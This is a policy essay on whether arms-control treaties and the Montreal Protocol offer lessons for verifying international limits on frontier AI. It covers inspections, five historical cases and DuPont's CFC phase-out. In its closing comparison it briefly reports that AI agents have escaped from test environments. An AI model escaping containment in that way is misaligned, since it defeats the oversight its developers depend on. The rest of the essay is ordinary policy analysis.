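A promise to delay pretraining a frontier model would be much easier to verify than a promise not to use a finished model for research during a waiting period. Pretraining occupies a great many chips for a long time, so inspectors would have a good chance of noticing if a company broke its promise. Research with a finished model is harder to detect because a few researchers could do it on a small number of chips. However, the AI Futures Project expects the waiting period, which is harder to verify, to gain far more time than a single delay.

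A device like the INF sensor might help by reporting how much computing a training run had used without revealing the model. An experiment described by von Hippel and his colleagues suggests such ideas are worth testing even when officials think they won't work. American negotiators had said it was impossible to tell nuclear cruise missiles from ordinary ones without intrusive checks. In July 1989, Soviet physicists flew a neutron detector past one of their own warships in a helicopter and detected a nuclear warhead from 70 metres away. But plutonium gives off neutrons whatever its owner does, whereas a company could try to falsify its computer records.

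Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. The outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit could do this for competing American companies, which share a legal system and can sue an evaluator who leaks their secrets. Using a third party would be harder between the United States and China, because each would worry that the other's spies had infiltrated the inspectors, as the CIA did in Iraq.

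Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites that play no part in national security. AI companies that work for armies and intelligence agencies are making their data centres less like such sites. Governments that want inspections later may have a reason to keep military work on separate machines now.

Inspections don't have to be perfect, however. American officials knew the Soviets could hide some violations of the INF Treaty, but thought inspections would catch enough that cheating wouldn't be worth the risk. An AI agreement could meet the same standard if a small violation brought little advantage. That would be much harder if AI could improve itself so quickly that a few weeks of secret work produced a decisive lead.

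### The five cases compared

Of the five cases, only the INF Treaty combined a heavy cost of racing, a new leader who wanted to stop, and inspections both sides could accept. Five cases are too few to show that a successful agreement needs all three, and the interwar limits on battleships worked for over a decade without inspectors. But the table shows that better information was not enough to stop the side that was ahead.

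| Case | Information | Verification | Cost of racing | Change of leadership | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, 1939–45 | Captured papers showed in 1944 that Germany was far behind | No agreement to verify | About $2 billion, most of it already gone by the time the fear proved false | Truman succeeded Roosevelt in April 1945 and continued the project | America finished the bomb and used it |
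| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Satellites showed in 1961 that America was ahead | Satellites could count missiles, but there was no agreement until 1972 | High, but affordable for America | Kennedy succeeded Eisenhower and ordered more missiles | American building continued and the Soviets caught up |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Neither side learned anything that reassured it | The plan included international ownership and inspections, which the Soviets rejected | Heavy for the war-damaged Soviet Union, but Stalin accepted it | Stalin stayed in power | The plan failed and the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949 |
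| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The West learned the scale of Soviet cheating only after 1989 | None | Low compared with nuclear weapons | Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, but Soviet leaders did not follow | America stopped and the Soviets expanded in secret |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Both sides came to see limited inspections as less risky | Five types of on-site inspection, plus satellites | Soviet military spending took up 15–20% of the economy | Gorbachev took power in 1985 | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, and America withdrew in 2019 |

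## Why did the Montreal Protocol change what chemical companies did?

The gases that damaged the ozone layer were products that private companies competed to sell, unlike Cold War missiles, which governments ordered. In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of the most important of these gases, and they later banned them. DuPont, the largest producer, had fought regulation for about a decade before supporting it. New science and public alarm had made strict rules likely, and DuPont expected to earn more from replacements if the rules also applied to its competitors. Leading AI developers have no comparable replacement to sell, which is the biggest weakness in the analogy between ozone and AI.

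### How CFCs damage the ozone layer

Researchers at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in the 1920s. Refrigerator makers liked them because earlier coolants could catch fire or poison people. Other manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, insulating foam and especially spray cans.

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives the reaction, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. Some CFCs last for a century or more, and other countries' emissions still harm a country that has stopped using them.

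### From opposition to a phase-out

In the mid-1970s, DuPont had more than half of America's capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, reconstruct DuPont's decisions with help from company officials. The company promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. But it asked Congress to wait two or three years for that research, and warned that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans.

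Johnson Wax, which bought CFCs for its sprays, announced in 1975 that it would stop using them, and other large brands followed. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in all but essential sprays. European governments refused to do the same, and American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. DuPont now had more factory capacity than it needed, and CFC prices barely kept up with inflation for over a decade.

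In 1980 the EPA proposed extending the controls to other uses and eventually banning CFCs. DuPont helped to organise an industry alliance against the plan. DuPont's scientists had already identified several substitutes, but some were toxic and the rest cost too much to compete with CFCs. The National Academy of Sciences then cut its estimate of future ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. Regulation now seemed less likely, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

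In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Ozone there had fallen by about 40% since 1957, far faster than anyone had predicted. Scientists disagreed about whether industrial chlorine was responsible, but EPA officials were soon calling for an immediate 85% cut in CFC production. In June 1986, two DuPont scientists began their own review. They found that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested.

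DuPont came out in favour of worldwide limits that September. In its published statement, the company said it still saw no immediate hazard from current emissions but thought it prudent to limit them while research continued. It said substitutes could be on sale in about five years if the market or regulators provided the incentive.

A year later, DuPont accepted the 50% cut agreed in Montreal, but not a complete phase-out. On March 4, 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to Greenpeace's *Du Pont*. Eleven days later, an expert panel that included a DuPont scientist reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%. On March 24, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. At the time, substitutes for refrigeration were still at least five years away,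 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

### Science, public pressure or profit?

DuPont said it had simply followed the science. This fits its conduct in March 1988, when the panel's findings were the only obvious thing to change between Heckert's letter and the announcement. It fits less well with DuPont's earlier and more important decision to endorse limits. Strong evidence that chlorine had caused the hole came a year after that decision, when governments had already signed the Protocol. European producers could read the same research but kept resisting limits.

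The difference between the American and European companies is probably the best evidence that money mattered. Imperial Chemical Industries, the main British producer, still sold CFCs for sprays, and an international ban would have ended that business, which DuPont had already lost. Sunstein points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that in its first proposal, in 1983, the American government asked other countries to adopt a ban that America already had.

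Public pressure shrank DuPont's market considerably in the 1970s, but the company still didn't support regulation. The pressure had more effect in 1986 because it made new laws more likely. The head of the industry alliance thought that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. So did the division's environmental manager, who was one of the two scientists who carried out DuPont's review. An international treaty would probably be slower than the EPA's plans, and it would also bind foreign competitors. DuPont knew from the aerosol ban how rules that didn't bind those competitors could hurt its business.

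Maxwell and Briscoe think the image of a "hole" attracted attention that a "decreasing trend" never could have. This is the closest the ozone story comes to successful reframing. But the new word came with a new and alarming measurement, and the word seems to have influenced DuPont mostly by changing which laws the company expected.

DuPont also stood to profit. It expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much as the two most common CFCs, which had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. Making the substitutes took expertise and hundreds of millions of dollars, so DuPont would have fewer competitors. Customers could afford the higher price because coolant was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. But they had no reason to switch while they could still buy cheap CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create demand for the substitutes.

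European companies suspected DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe found only limited progress, and the basic chemistry was several years old by 1986. Rabe (2026) gives more weight to the expertise and patents American companies were acquiring in the next generation of chemicals. Either way, DuPont had abandoned its substitutes when regulation looked unlikely and returned to them when it looked likely. That suggests the prospect of binding rules made more difference than any invention.

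DuPont's actions after 1988 also fit the profit explanation. In January 1990, it testified that a phase-out by mid-1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. A year later, with its substitutes closer to market, it encouraged the EPA to speed up the phase-out. New measurements over the Arctic may have helped change its position. But it also resisted limits on HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs and which it hoped to sell in their place.

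These explanations work better together than separately. Science and public alarm made regulation likely, and the prospect of selling substitutes made it attractive to DuPont. Other accounts explain the government's decision rather than DuPont's. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, called a cost-benefit study by the president's economic advisers a "major break" in the Reagan administration's internal debate. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental law and policy, mostly credits the 50% cut to American officials who held to an extreme position through months of opposition.

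### Why the United States wanted a treaty

Sunstein reprints the EPA's estimates of what the United States would gain and lose, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | America acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 1,352 | 3,554 |

Most of the benefits came from preventing skin cancer deaths as late as 2165, so their size depends heavily on how much one values lives saved in the distant future. But the EPA put the benefits of acting alone at about 65 times the costs. Even if it had exaggerated the benefits tenfold, the United States would still have gained by cutting its CFCs whatever other countries did. Sunstein concludes that the problem was not a prisoner's dilemma, at least for America.

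However, the United States could only have delayed ozone loss by acting alone. The EPA expected that, without controls, the world would lose 15.7% of its ozone by 2050 and 50% by 2100. American cuts alone would have reduced the loss to 10.4% in 2050, but only to 49% in 2100, because other countries' emissions would have kept growing. With the treaty, the expected loss in 2100 was 1.2%.

### How the treaty kept countries in

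The Protocol limited each country's consumption of CFCs as well as its production. It defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country couldn't meet its target by closing a factory and buying the same chemicals abroad. The cuts were also permanent, so companies could expect customers not to return to the old chemicals.

Members agreed not to trade in CFCs, or in products containing them, with countries that stayed out. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, says members never had to carry out this threat because everyone believed it. Members didn't want production to move to countries without limits, so they had a reason of their own to stop this trade.

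As more countries joined the protocol, those outside it had fewer countries to trade with, until staying out no longer made sense (Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains Barrett's argument). To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 countries, trade in the restricted goods with any one partner is worth 1 to a country, and phasing out CFCs costs a country 21.

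| Other countries that have joined | Loss from staying out | Loss from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 59 in trade with outsiders + 21 = 80 |
| 60 | 60 | 39 + 21 = 60 |
| 70 | 70 | 29 + 21 = 50 |

Once more than 60 others have joined, a country does better by joining too, even if it doesn't care about ozone. If richer countries pay 20 of the 21, the tipping point falls to 50.

The threat of losing trade therefore turns membership into something like an assurance game, in which a country benefits from joining only if enough others join. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, call this a coordination game "at best", and such games can also end with nearly every country staying out. The first members need another reason to join. The United States had one, the benefit to its own people's health, and the 46 countries that ratified first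 included all the major producers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

India and China pointed out that richer countries, with less than a quarter of the world's people, had produced over 90% of its CFCs. The treaty let developing countries increase their CFC use up to a set level for ten years before they had to cut it. In 1990, richer members agreed to pay developing countries' extra costs of compliance through the Multilateral Fund. Richer members had contributed more than $2.5 billion by 2009, according to Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009).

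Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 agreement a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution. Governments improved it over time, adjusting or amending it seven times by 1998. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. They took advice from a panel of experts, some of whom came from the industries that would have to make the changes. When somebody developed a good substitute, the panel could recommend phasing out the chemical it replaced, so companies that invented substitutes could expect the treaty to bring them customers.

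Sunstein reports that by 2007, worldwide emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%. Every country had ratified the treaty by 2009. The transition cost less than expected, partly because some customers found ways to do without DuPont's substitutes. Electronics companies, for example, began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them altogether.

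### Illegal CFC-11 in eastern China

From 2010, countries reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. But in 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that the amount in the air had been falling more slowly than expected since about 2012, probably because someone was making it again.

Rigby, Park, Saito and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China in a 2019 study cited by Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded bursts of CFC-11, and the researchers used wind models to work out where it had come from. They estimated that eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Emissions fell sharply after the findings became public and the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers.

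Other countries could discover this without access to the factories, because the gas escaped into air they could test. But the first public report came about five years after the increase began.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

| Condition | CFCs | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Fewer than six major companies | Holds |
| Measurable product | Tonnes of gas, detectable in the air | Partly holds |
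| Profitable substitute | Chemicals the same companies could sell for more | Does not hold |
| Agreed harm | Measured ozone loss and a known link to skin cancer | Partly holds |
| Penalty for staying out | Loss of trade with members | Does not hold |

Some advocates of international control of AI treat the Protocol as a model. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) cites it as a precedent for a single international AI project, and the Center for Humane Technology interviewed Susan Solomon, one of the scientists who investigated the ozone hole, for a podcast episode on its lessons for AI. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* cites the Protocol more cautiously, as evidence that countries have done similar things before, not as evidence that an AI treaty would be normal or easy.

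On Dlal's forum page, one writer calls ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" and a misleading guide to AI, because there were few factories and substitution was simple. Another replies that solving it still took international cooperation, and that the AI industry is also concentrated. Barrett agrees that conditions were unusually favourable but thinks the problem looks easy only in hindsight. DuPont's history supports him, since the company had known about possible substitutes for years but had not pursued them.

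The forum reply is right that the AI industry is concentrated. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that international rules could focus on the 5 to 10 biggest companies, and that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers. But the reply's writer also says all the frontier labs are in one country, which overlooks Chinese companies only a few months behind. An AI treaty would probably need both the United States and China from the start, as the Montreal Protocol needed the main CFC producers.

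Harm is harder to measure for AI than for CFCs. A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever makes it, so limiting the tonnes produced limits the damage. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on the computing power used in training would not stop AI from improving, because companies would still find better data and algorithms. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to get the same effect.

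Governments would also have much less time to notice a violation of an AI treaty. Finke suggests letting members leave with four months' notice, because one company built a frontier data centre in about that time and someone outside the treaty might do the same. Governments took five years to notice the CFC-11 violation, and an AI treaty could fail in that time.

As for agreement about the harm, Europeans accused the Americans of "scare-mongering" about ozone in the 1980s, much as China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of "fearmongering" in 2026. But any country could measure ozone loss. AI agents have escaped from test environments, yet nobody can measure how close that brings the world to a catastrophe. The expected costs differ too. Sunstein contrasts the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which the United States rejected because it expected to lose more than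 it would gain. The White House's opposition to slowing AI looks more like the US position on Kyoto.

No AI treaty exists, so countries face no penalty for staying outside one. Finke assumes that a future treaty would rely mainly on countries' concern for their reputations. Access to chips might be a stronger incentive, because members that slowed down would have good reason to keep chips from outsiders that didn't. But American export controls currently apply to China whether or not it cooperates. They would work like the ozone treaty's trade ban only if the United States lifted them for countries that joined an AI treaty and complied.

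The most serious difference between the two cases is probably that AI developers have no substitute to sell. DuPont gave up an ageing product with thin profits and kept its customers. A frontier developer that accepted a limit would hold back its most valuable product while demand for it was growing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists identifiable alternative technologies among the conditions that made the ozone treaty work. The closest equivalent for AI might be a model whose safety outsiders could verify, if customers would pay more for it or the law required it. A company good at making such models could then profit from strict rules, as DuPont did.

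Its competitors would no doubt accuse it of regulatory capture, as Sacks accused Anthropic. Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont and the environmentalists as a coalition of "the green and the greedy", and recommend looking for more such coalitions. DuPont's rivals rightly suspected that it would profit from the rules, but the rules still protected the ozone layer.
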